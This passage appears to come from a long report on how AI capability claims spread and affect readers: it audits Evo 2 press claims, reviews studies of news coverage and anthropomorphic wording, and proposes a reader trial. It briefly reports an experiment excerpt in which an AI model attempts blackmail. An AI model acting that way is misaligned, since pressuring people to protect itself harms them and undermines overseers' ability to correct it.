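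The release also reports "over 90% accuracy" in telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, but the closest figures in the preprint's main text are scores of 0.94 and 0.95 on a different measure. That measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one. It can differ greatly from accuracy. If 80% of mutations were harmless, a program that called every mutation harmless would be 80% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5, no better than guessing. The scores, though impressive, also came from a second network that the researchers had trained specifically on BRCA1 mutations, using Evo 2's internal representations as input.

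The release makes the safety exclusion sound wider than it was. It says that the scientists left out "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but the exclusion described in the preprint applies to viruses, and many pathogens are bacteria. In one of the preprint's own demonstrations, Evo 2 wrote versions of the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, and nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families.

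The broadest coverage claim comes from Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology and accelerates the future*, published by the university where Brian Hie, another of the project's leaders, works. It states just below the headline, and again in the text, that the training data include "all known living species". This is false. In the interview that follows, Hie puts the number of plant and animal genomes at about 15,000, while biologists have named more than a million species of animals alone. Hie also calls the data "like a representative snapshot of all species on Earth". A writer could easily shorten that to "all known living species" without anyone intending hype.

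The false version is in the most prominent position, and the figures that correct it are further down. This is the pattern that matters most in the health studies, whose coders looked at the title and first two sentences because the main claims are usually there. A journalist who read the whole interview could have avoided the mistake.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed Evo 2 paper in 2026. In a post marking the publication, Arc Institute described the original Evo 2 model as the "largest fully open biological AI model to date", which fits the comparison in the preprint much better. In March 2026, Stanford added an editor's note about the year of peer review and new laboratory tests, but left the phrase "all known living species" in place.

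The post also describes experiments that had used Evo 2 by then. Researchers trained it further on thousands of genomes of phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and used it to design new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 reproduced and stopped the target bacteria from growing. In another experiment, researchers used Evo 2 with other models to design DNA that would be more accessible in one type of human cell than in another, and 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference. They also designed DNA with a pattern of open and closed regions that would spell out messages in Morse code. When collaborators put this DNA into mouse cells, the pattern closely matched the predictions.

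A success rate of 16 in 285 is better than it sounds, because these were complete genomes and a single error in a vital gene can stop a virus from working. The result is strong evidence that the model can help to design simple living systems. It does not fully support the 2025 release, which described Evo 2 as able to design genomes as long as those of simple bacteria. Evo 2 had produced sequences of that length, but the researchers had assessed them only by computer. The phages that worked in the laboratory have 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA, about a hundredth the length of the *Mycoplasma* genome.

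The Arc Institute reports that an outside group studying farm animals got an AUROC of 0.92 when it used Evo 2 to sort genetic variants. The score fell to 0.84, still well above chance, when the group compared only variants of the same type. Part of the first score therefore came from recognising the type of variant, which is an easier task.

The phage experiment also shows how a simplified statement can make people expect too little. In the Stanford interview, Hie said the team had "left out the genomes of viruses", but they had left out only those that infect eukaryotes and had trained the model on phages from the start. A reader who took the remark literally would have concluded that Evo 2 could not design a working virus, but designing one turned out to be one of its most notable successes.

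## How news reports describe what AI can do

Health reporters' stories stay close to press releases, but nobody has traced AI claims from announcement to news story on the same scale as health claims. Researchers have instead studied the news text alone, measuring its tone, its grand language and its use for machines of verbs that normally describe people. None of the studies below counted claims that a model captures a whole field, so they give only indirect evidence on whether journalists repeat such claims.

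### Elite newspapers before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from the year to June 2022 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Of these, 100 came from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three trained coders recorded whether each article mentioned benefits and costs, which of the two dominated, and whom the journalist quoted.

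The coders also looked for two kinds of rhetoric. Hype rhetoric expressed extremely positive or grandiose expectations, for example by calling AI revolutionary or comparing it to the mastery of fire. Disappointment rhetoric described AI as falling short of what people had once expected. The researchers counted a whole period as hype only if coverage also increased. Coverage in these papers had peaked in 2019 and had dipped by the year they studied.

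Most of the articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment. A few contained hype, usually in one or two sentences connected to someone with a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common and sometimes ran through a whole article, including the headline. Overall, 46% of the articles emphasised benefits and 37% emphasised costs. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable, with 58% emphasising benefits, but it used no more hype than the other two and ran several articles criticising it.

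This is good evidence that these papers did not simply repeat grand promises. It is weaker evidence about narrower claims, such as how much a model covers. An otherwise cautious article can avoid hype and still say in passing, falsely, that a model learned from the entire internet.

Cautious reports can also mislead. In late June 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers were saying it was time to reset expectations. Other articles predicted small, gradual changes, and some welcomed slow progress because it would preserve jobs. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the *Journal* report. Much of the criticism may have been fair to the systems of the time, but a reader who took it as a forecast would have expected far too little. Vicsek and colleagues point out that articles about AI's present limits can imply that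 the future will be much the same, even if they make no prediction.

### Sources and tone

An article's tone varied greatly with who it quoted. Vicsek and colleagues counted sources as invested if they were involved in the AI product under discussion, whether at a company or a university.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
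| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap between 71% and 12% should not be attributed entirely to sourcing, because the topic may determine both the sources and the tone. A journalist covering a new product will interview its makers, and one investigating a biased system will look for critics. The outlets also differed in both sources and tone. The comparison between the first two rows is probably the most relevant to an editor deciding whether to ask for an outside opinion, but it has the same weakness.

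Of the articles that quoted only the makers, 21% still emphasised costs, and in these the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38% in *The New York Times* and 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*, although these percentages are based on small numbers of articles.

Articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as those that quoted only outsiders. Of all the articles sampled, 41% compared the present with the future, and most of those described an improvement. The optimism was therefore mostly in predictions that readers could not yet check.

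Earlier research had described AI coverage as led by industry. Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the British media by Brennen and colleagues, and note that critics blamed business influence for coverage that played down risks. Industry was still the most common source in 2021–22, with people from companies appearing in 155 of the 208 articles, compared with 134 for experts outside companies, 35 for politicians and officials, and eight for activists. But 30% of the articles with a company source emphasised downsides, so being a source did not give companies control over the coverage.

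### Coverage after ChatGPT

Elite newspapers are a poor guide to what most people read, partly because many of them charge for access. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after.

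Researchers used software to label the role that each phrase plays in a sentence, such as who is giving a warning and what it is about. The share of articles with at least one expression of danger or risk rose from 38% to 45% between the two periods studied. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Fraud and other specific misuses accounted for much of the increase, but vague threats also roughly doubled.

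News coverage with a darker tone can still present AI as highly capable. A journalist who warns that AI could take control of civilisation attributes far more ability to it than one who writes a favourable article about a scheduling tool. Counting the benefits and harms mentioned in articles therefore doesn't show whether journalists present AI as strong or weak. Vicsek and colleagues mention the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe, and suggest that such coverage grew after ChatGPT's release.

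*Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (Bareis, 2026) argues that alarm and praise fed the same hype. Bareis read the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by well-known technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. The title comes from ChatGPT's early landing page, which invited users to ask it anything. Meta's chatbot had a similar line. The phrase is a coverage claim because it suggests that the system can answer every question. But ChatGPT at first could not look anything up and relied on what it had learned from text collected in 2021. The pages for Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat were more sober, so a company could launch a chatbot without such a claim.

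Bareis found that the newspaper ran headlines such as "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us" and an article about an "arms race" that had changed Silicon Valley forever. He concludes that the language of battle came more from the newspaper than from the companies' chief executives. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Journalists can evidently add drama, as some health reporters do when they overstate a finding that the press release did not.

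His study shows what dramatic coverage looked like but not how common it was. He gives no counts, and he chose the 86 articles from several hundred search results because they focused on what chatbots could do. Some of his own statements go too far in the other direction. He calls what language models write "always fictional" and says the models were not designed for facts or logic. But a correct answer is not fiction in any ordinary sense, and by 2026 language models were proving open problems in mathematics. He also treats warnings of human extinction as speculation that distracts from present harms, although people still disagree about how likely extinction is.

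### Verbs that treat AI as a person

Claims that AI comprehends something often take the form of a verb, as in "AI understands" or "ChatGPT knows". Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with verbs of thinking such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". The pairings were less frequent than earlier research and commentary had led them to expect. *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) quotes Aune as saying the result was "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

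The researchers then read the pairings in context and found that many did not make AI sound human. "AI needs data", for example, doesn't imply desire any more than "the car needs petrol" does. "AI means" can introduce a consequence, as in "AI means fewer jobs". "Learns" is harder to classify, because specialists read it as a technical term and lay readers may picture a student. Mackiewicz therefore places such language on a spectrum and thinks fixed lists of forbidden words are a mistake. She advises writers to consider how their audience will understand a word.

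The search covered only two names for the technology, so it would miss sentences that used "the chatbot", "the model", "it" or the names of other systems. It would also miss the *New York Times* writer's remark that AlphaZero "seemed to express insight", both because the subject is AlphaZero and because the human trait is in a noun. The search found that one obvious form of comprehension claim is uncommon in the news, but other forms could still be frequent.

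Results from the free news sites are similar. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking. These made up 3.2% of sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release and 2.3% afterwards. Many of the later ones reported a chatbot's output with phrases such as "the AI wrote", which attribute words to the system but not necessarily an understanding of them.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a measure of anthropomorphic language that does not depend on a list of verbs. It hides the name of the technology in a sentence and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

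A = ln [P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)],

where the human pronouns include "he" and "she" and the non-human ones include "it". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is ln 2, or about 0.7. A score of zero means that both kinds fit equally well, and a negative score means that "it" fits better.

They applied the measure to about 600,000 research abstracts from 2007 to 2023 and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited such papers. The news scored higher than the abstracts overall and in each of the ten largest research fields. Scores rose over time in the papers but not significantly in the news. The verbs most typical of human-like news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". "Understand" stood out only in papers on computational linguistics. The human-like language in headlines therefore seems to have described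 actions and contests more than comprehension.

A higher score does not mean that the typical headline treats software as a person. In a random sample of sentences that Cheng and colleagues used to check the measure, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. The measure also can't distinguish a claim from its denial. One of their high-scoring examples says that large language models "don't actually think", while a sentence crediting DeepMind's models with the ability to mimic human cognition scored low.

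Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, later used a simpler version of this measure, counting the abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above zero. Among computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it reached 48%. These figures cover only papers, but journalists draw on papers, and a reporter who copied their wording would now print more language that describes AI as human-like.

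### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had people label every claim in 49 news articles from the BBC, *The New York Times* and the technology site The Register, and in about 600 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology. The researchers classed verbs such as "understands" and "knows" as explicitly anthropomorphic. They classed as ambiguous verbs such as "learnt" and "predicted", which specialists take as technical.

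| | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with explicit wording | 3% | 7% |
| Claims with explicit or ambiguous wording | 23% | 24% |
| Documents with any explicit wording | 13% | 47% |
| Documents with any explicit or ambiguous wording | 64% | 88% |

Explicitly anthropomorphic language appeared in nearly half of these news articles but in only 7% of their claims, so the choice of measure affects how common it seems. The articles had about 15 claims each and the abstracts about six, so an article had more chances to include at least one anthropomorphic claim. The overall share of claims that were anthropomorphic was almost the same in news and research, but explicitly anthropomorphic claims were about two and a half times as common in the news. The summary at the top of the paper gives the share of abstracts with some anthropomorphic wording as 74%, but the paper's own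 counts support 64%.

Estimates of how common anthropomorphic language is also depend on the measure. Shardlow and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between AnthroScore and their human labels for research abstracts. Using the simpler version of AnthroScore, Ibrahim and Cheng estimated that 11% of abstracts in the main archive of language-technology papers were anthropomorphic by 2022, while human readers put the share at 64% for a leading conference in that archive the same year. A large part of the gap probably comes from words like "learnt", which the human readers counted as ambiguous. The automated scores are therefore more useful for following trends than for estimating how common such language is.

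A careful article can also have a dramatic headline. Cheng and colleagues measured titles and opening lines, where writers try hardest to attract attention, while Vicsek and colleagues coded whole articles, where qualifications may surround a sentence or two of hype. Bareis accuses *The New York Times* of making headlines from interview remarks taken out of context. His reading and the analysis of the three dailies both cover that newspaper, but one sample comes from a dip in attention and the other from the excitement after ChatGPT, so both accounts could be right.

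The biggest gap in the evidence is on claims about coverage and scale. Phrases such as "the largest model in biology" and "trained on all known living species" contain no verb of thinking and no talk of revolution, and they could appear in an article with a balanced tone. To find out how often journalists print such claims, and how often the claims are wrong, researchers would have to check each one against the developer's documentation, as they can for Evo 2. Of the three kinds of whole-domain claim, only comprehension claims have been even roughly counted, and their most obvious forms are a small minority of what journalists write about AI.

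These studies show what journalists printed, not what readers believed afterward. On the free news sites, sentences that describe AI as thinking or speaking became a smaller share of the coverage after ChatGPT's release, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage grew so much. The influence of such language may have grown if beliefs depend on how often people see it, or shrunk if they depend on how typical it seems. Many people also read only the headline, and some distrust whatever they read about AI.

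## Experiments on readers

Whole-domain claims can mislead people only if readers infer abilities from them. To test whether they do, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same technology and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the descriptions. Most of the experiments below concern anthropomorphic language, so they are mainly relevant to comprehension claims.

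### Changing only the wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 adults in the United States. Each had read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. In each pair, one group read a version with anthropomorphic language and the other a version without it. A fifth group read about the dangers of AI.

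The researchers made each matched pair by editing the same excerpts while trying to keep the facts the same. They replaced verbs that suggest a mind with ones that do not, so that a model "thinks about" a problem in one version and "processes" it in the other. They also changed who did the work, for example from a model that performs a task to people who use the model to perform it.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading, which gave 13 outcomes. For each one, the effect of the wording is

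δ = (after − before, anthropomorphic text) − (after − before, plain text).

The researchers then calculated a Bayes factor, BF₀₁, which is the probability of the answers if the wording had no effect, divided by their probability if it had one. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect, values below 1/3 as moderate evidence of an effect, and anything in between as inconclusive.

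| Outcome | BF₀₁, both technologies | BF₀₁, language models only |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.67 | 2.64 |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 6.36 | 4.91 |
| AI's own responsibility for harm | 7.32 | 2.82 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 7.14 | 1.94 |
| AI will be as good as doctors | 4.93 | 2.05 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.19 | 6.72 |
| AI will be as good as teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 |
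| Would prefer AI to teachers | 5.87 | 3.68 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.90 | 4.35 |
| AI can substitute for human contact | 3.82 | 2.44 |
| Combined score for the six items above | 9.17 | 3.28 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 7.96 | 3.08 |
| AI is good or bad for society | 8.21 | 6.64 |

With the technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The exception was the question of whether AI will be at least as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. Among people who read about language models, the share who thought so rose from 30% to 34% after the anthropomorphic text and barely changed after the plain one. With 13 outcomes, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

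It still deserves some attention, because only two of the 13 outcomes measure beliefs about how able AI will be, and whole-domain claims are about ability. The result for doctors favoured no effect when the researchers combined the technologies, but it was inconclusive for language models alone. The experiment is therefore least decisive on the beliefs most relevant here. Even those two outcomes concern AI in a decade or two, and none of the 13 covers beliefs about what a particular model can do now.

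A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would typically be about an eighth of the scale, which is 12.5 percentage points for the questions about doctors and teachers. That is a large effect to expect from changing verbs. They also repeated the analysis for each technology with an expected effect half as large. The Bayes factors roughly halved, and the number of outcomes for language models that clearly favoured no effect fell from seven to two. If the combined Bayes factor for doctors fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 4.93 to about 2.5. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it can't rule out an effect of about five points on beliefs about ability.

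The set-up may also have reduced the effect of the wording. Both texts on language models included excerpts from OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, which compared the model's results on hard tests to those of PhD students. Readers of either version therefore had the same strong evidence of ability, whereas "understands biology" may be all that a reader remembers from a real announcement. The researchers also excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so the participants had read more closely than most people read the news. And 89% of them had used a chatbot, so they could draw on their own experience, while wording could matter more for a model that few readers will ever try.

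In an earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for 16 fictional AI products in eight pairs, such as two tutoring apps or two self-driving vehicles. Each of 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, saw one product in each pair described anthropomorphically and the other plainly, and had to choose between them. Participants picked the anthropomorphic description 51% of the time, both when asked which product they would trust for their own use and when asked which would give better output, a question close to a judgement of capability.

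Descriptions of a product as something that knows, believes or decides did slightly better, at 53% on the question about output. These descriptions were the closest the experiment came to a claim of comprehension. But the preference came from the first of two rounds, in which the researchers used such words for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and 55% chose them. In the second round, they used similar wording for tutoring and shopping apps, and 51% chose it. The recommendation systems and assistants, now described as acting independently, got 50%. If mental verbs reliably made products sound more capable, the tutoring and shopping apps should have shown a preference similar to the one in the first round.

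Because participants had to choose one of the two products, the results can't show whether they overrated or underrated AI. Many explained that they distrusted both products and had chosen the one that could do less damage, but they still counted as preferring it.

The comments also show that plain wording can mislead. When Inie and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in one pitch, a participant wrote that they would trust that product with their data "more than any AI". In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 38 of 200 people failed the comprehension test after reading the plain text on language models, compared with 25 of 200 after reading the anthropomorphic one. That gap could be due to chance, but removing every human-like word might make a text harder to follow.

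In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them to judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to those judgements or to trust in the AI's ability, but people who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. Trustworthiness is partly a moral quality, so readers seem to have taken the word in its usual sense without concluding that the cars would drive better.

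### Changing the message

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the text on dangers had a much larger effect than any change of verbs. The 97 people who read it had a worse view of AI's effect on society afterwards and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed as if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

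Those figures compare the same people before and after, with no control group, and the questions about testing differed between the two surveys. The other four groups answered the same questions, so they can serve as a comparison. Their ratings rose slightly on both outcomes, while the danger group's ratings fell by 0.40 points for society and 0.32 for testing. The danger text lowered both ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale, relative to the other groups.

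The same comparison helps interpret the answers about losing control of AI, where the researchers found no clear change after the danger text. Agreement fell in every group because the statements in the second survey were more extreme. It fell by 0.14 points after the danger text, about 0.35 after the texts on language models, and about 0.72 after those on recommendation systems. The choice of technology therefore made a difference of nearly 0.4 points, while the choice of wording made a difference of about 0.1 for language models and 0.06 in the opposite direction for recommendation systems.

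Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to a text's substance than to anthropomorphic language. That seems right, although the danger text does not fully separate the two. The researchers left its wording unedited, and one excerpt described an AI model attempting blackmail, which is both alarming and human-like. They also report strong evidence that people who read the danger text used more anthropomorphic language in a later writing task, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

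The experiment included the danger text to show that the method could detect a change in views. The method detected a change for two outcomes, neither of which concerned AI's ability. The results on whether AI will be as good as doctors or teachers were inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that any text, read in one sitting, could change such expectations.

Short videos have changed people's beliefs about the mental capacities of language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people in the United States to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same introduction, narrator and primer on how models learn from data. They differed in one section, which presented language models as machines with inner workings,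 as tools for particular tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own.

Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the companion video gave cognitive capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, an average of 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, did not differ. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later.

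This is the best evidence here that a short message can make people credit AI with more understanding. However, the companion video argued for a view of what language models are, which is a much bigger intervention than changing a verb. It also ran longer than most people spend reading a press release.

Two experiments in Germany varied both the slant of an article and how human-like a chatbot seemed. In the experiment on articles, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news story about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Each came in three forms: one described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, one as precise and objective, and one used neither description.

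The researchers report that progress framing alone raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale and machine-like wording alone raised it by 0.48. For a participant with average knowledge and experience of AI, adding up the effects in their statistical model gives the following differences in trust compared with the risk article with neither description.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
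|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The article's slant made almost no difference once the article contained either description. Averaged over the three rows, progress framing added only about 0.14 points. The favourable messages did not reinforce one another, which suggests that a second boast in the same announcement might add little to the first. Silva Luna and colleagues had instead expected the wording to help most in the progress article.

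Data quality is a concern. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the participants. They raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data.

In the other German experiment, 868 people read an article on AI and labour shortages, again with a slant towards progress or risk, and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The slant had no direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot or how credible and useful they found it. A few minutes of use may outweigh what people have read, but the article and the conversation were on different subjects, so this is a weak test. Giving the chatbot a human name, a face and a warm manner made people feel more connected to it but didn't make them trust it more overall.

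In a May 2024 survey experiment in the United States, 3,165 respondents read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a definition. The articles changed beliefs about AI's effects on society and support for developing it. A single sentence had little effect in a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, where 59% supported AI's development after a positive sentence, 55% after a negative one and 58% after neither. Claims that a model captures a whole field are often a single sentence too. But the questions in these experiments were about whether AI is good for people, and a reader can think AI is extremely capable and still oppose it.

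### What the experiments measured

The results look contradictory mainly because "what people think of AI" covers several different beliefs. A person can believe that a model has something like a mind, that its answers are usually right, that it means well, or that it is good for society, and any of these can change without the others. People who say that a model "knows things", for example, do not necessarily expect better answers from it. In the clearest case, the companion video raised ratings of knowing and reasoning, but its viewers trusted the output of language models less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77).

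This matters for the third premise of the argument, that readers infer abilities from the wording. In these experiments, describing AI as a tool, or as precise and objective, raised trust most. Critics of anthropomorphic language tend to treat belief in a machine's mind and overconfidence in its performance as one problem, but replacing that language with these descriptions might make people more likely to rely too heavily on a product.

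The second experiment by Chen and colleagues also looked at behaviour. Participants answered eight hard two-option factual questions, each after seeing an answer from a fictitious AI system. Half of the system's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some of the right ones. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with the self-contradictory answers. The researchers reasonably suggest that such messages may keep users vigilant. But in this design the self-contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, so trusting them less would not by itself have made anyone more accurate.

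The experiments also differ in whether they asked about AI in general or about one system. Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general, which most adults have already heard a lot about, so a few pages could add little. The German article described a single chatbot that participants had probably not heard of, and they then said whether they trusted it. Whole-domain claims are usually about a new model, so they are more like the German article in this respect. But the products in Inie's study were also new to participants, and wording made no overall difference there.

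What the researchers changed probably matters most. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" doesn't change the facts stated. Calling a chatbot precise and objective adds a claim about its quality, even though the German researchers classed it as a cue to the chatbot's identity. "Trained on all known living species" also adds a claim, and a reader who accepts it forms a new belief about the model, true or false. The finding that changing verbs had no effect is therefore poor evidence that such a statement is harmless. It is better evidence about sentences such as "the model understands DNA" in an article that also reports what the model can do.

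### Claims without a stated limit

None of these experiments varied a claim about coverage or scale. The closest evidence comes from research on generic statements, which describe a whole category without stating a limit. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is generic because it doesn't specify which statins, for whom or how often, and "The model understands biology" has the same form.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, most of them on undergraduates. Cimpian and colleagues found in 2010 that people took generic statements to apply to nearly all members of a category. DeJesus and colleagues found in 2019 that people considered a finding broader and more important when it was stated in the generic present tense rather than the past tense. "People benefit from this diet" thus seems broader and more important than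 "people benefited from this diet", although both could report the same trial. DeJesus's group and others also found that scientists often use generic statements to report results from small, unrepresentative samples.

The new experiment compared 192 laypeople with 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each saw 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent research, some generic, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Laypeople considered the generic statements broader and more credible than most of the scientists did, so the public can read a scientist's conclusion with fewer reservations than the scientist's colleagues would.

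The researchers asked the chatbots ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek the same questions, and they rated the generic statements even higher than laypeople did. In an earlier study, two of the researchers had found that language models sometimes replaced qualified claims with generic ones when summarising science. A reader who asks a chatbot about a new model may therefore get a stronger claim than the announcement made, even if no journalist was involved.

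This research applies fairly well to claims that an AI model understands a whole field. Peters and colleagues mention marketing that presented ChatGPT-5 as a "team of PhD-level experts in your pocket", a phrase that also doesn't specify which subjects or tasks it covers. If people read such phrases as they read generic statements about medicine, they will assume that the ability extends to nearly all subjects and tasks. But the experiment used conclusions from leading journals, and readers may be warier of an advertisement.

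Research on generic statements carries over less well to coverage claims. The word "all" removes the vagueness that makes generic statements interesting to study. If readers already take "trained on the genomes of living species" to mean nearly all species, adding "all" might change their beliefs very little, and giving a number might change them more. A coverage claim also describes the training data, so readers must then infer the model's ability, a step that generic statements about a treatment don't require.

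Claims about scale are even less like the statements tested in these studies. "The largest AI model in biology" compares one model with others and makes no generalisation. Readers might take size as a sign of quality, as some buyers do with the number of megapixels in a camera, or might ignore a figure that means nothing to them. The studies of generic statements and anthropomorphic language give little reason to expect one result over the other.

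### A trial of "all" and "largest"

Testing these claims directly would not be difficult. Evo 2 would suit such a trial, because its developers documented its training data and its failures as well as its successes. Participants would read a short announcement of a DNA model, with the name removed so that they could not look it up. For coverage, researchers would randomly assign them to one of three versions:

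- The model learned from "all known living species", the false statement that Stanford published.
- The model learned from more than 100,000 species, the figure in the Arc Institute's press release.
- The announcement says nothing about how many species the data cover.

The description of the model's size would vary independently, giving nine combinations in all. An announcement would call the model the largest in biology, say it has 40 billion parameters, or not mention its size. Half of the announcements would also include a caveat that the developers had left out viruses that infect animals and plants. Participants would learn afterwards which statements were false.

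The trial should ask what people expect the model to do, and not just whether they trust it. Participants could give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that each of these statements is true:

1. Some of the viruses designed with the model reproduced in the laboratory.
2. The model's scores for mutations in human viruses matched laboratory measurements.
3. The model beat the others tested at spotting harmful mutations in DNA that does not code for proteins.
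4. The model beat the others tested at spotting harmful single-letter changes in DNA that does.

For Evo 2, statements 1 and 3 are true and statements 2 and 4 are false. A participant's average probability minus 50% therefore shows whether they expect too much or too little. Their accuracy on the individual statements is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and researchers could pay people according to their score to encourage honest estimates.

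This would capture both kinds of error. Suppose the false claim "all known living species" raises every estimate by 20 points. Someone who would otherwise have said 30% for each statement now says 50%, and their score improves from 0.29 to 0.25. Someone who would have said 50% now says 70%, and their score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29. If people who saw the claim instead gave lower estimates than people who saw no coverage claim, that would be direct evidence that readers discount boasts too heavily.

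Comparing the four estimates would also show how readers interpret the claims. If a coverage claim raised all four equally, readers would be treating it as a general sign of quality. If the caveat lowered only the estimate for human viruses, they would be using what they had read about the data. If it lowered all four, readers would be underestimating what the model does well, and disclosing the caveat would put an honest developer at a disadvantage.

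The trial would need more people than most of the experiments above. Suppose that estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and that a difference of 5 points is worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual level of significance, each version of a claim needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392

people. With three versions, that is about 1,200 in total, and the same people can serve for both coverage and scale. Finding out whether the two claims reinforce each other is more expensive. An interaction of 5 points would take about 780 people in each of the nine combinations, or roughly 7,000. Asking for four estimates from each person would reduce these numbers somewhat.

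Two additions would bring the trial closer to ordinary reading. Some participants could see only a headline, and researchers could show some participants the same claim several more times before asking the questions again a week later. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might build up with repeated exposure, which a single-session experiment cannot detect.

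## How investors react to AI announcements

Economists use market prices to study how AI announcements change beliefs because investors, unlike survey respondents, can lose money if they are wrong. Investors' trades also move prices within minutes of an announcement, long before most of them could test a new model. However, prices respond to many other things too.

### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. The researcher first chooses which days to examine, often the day of the announcement and one day on either side. Earlier returns, usually covering several months, then show how the share normally moves with the market. The simplest model is

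expected return = α + β × market return,

where β is how much the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The actual return minus the expected return is the abnormal return. Adding up the abnormal returns over the chosen days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

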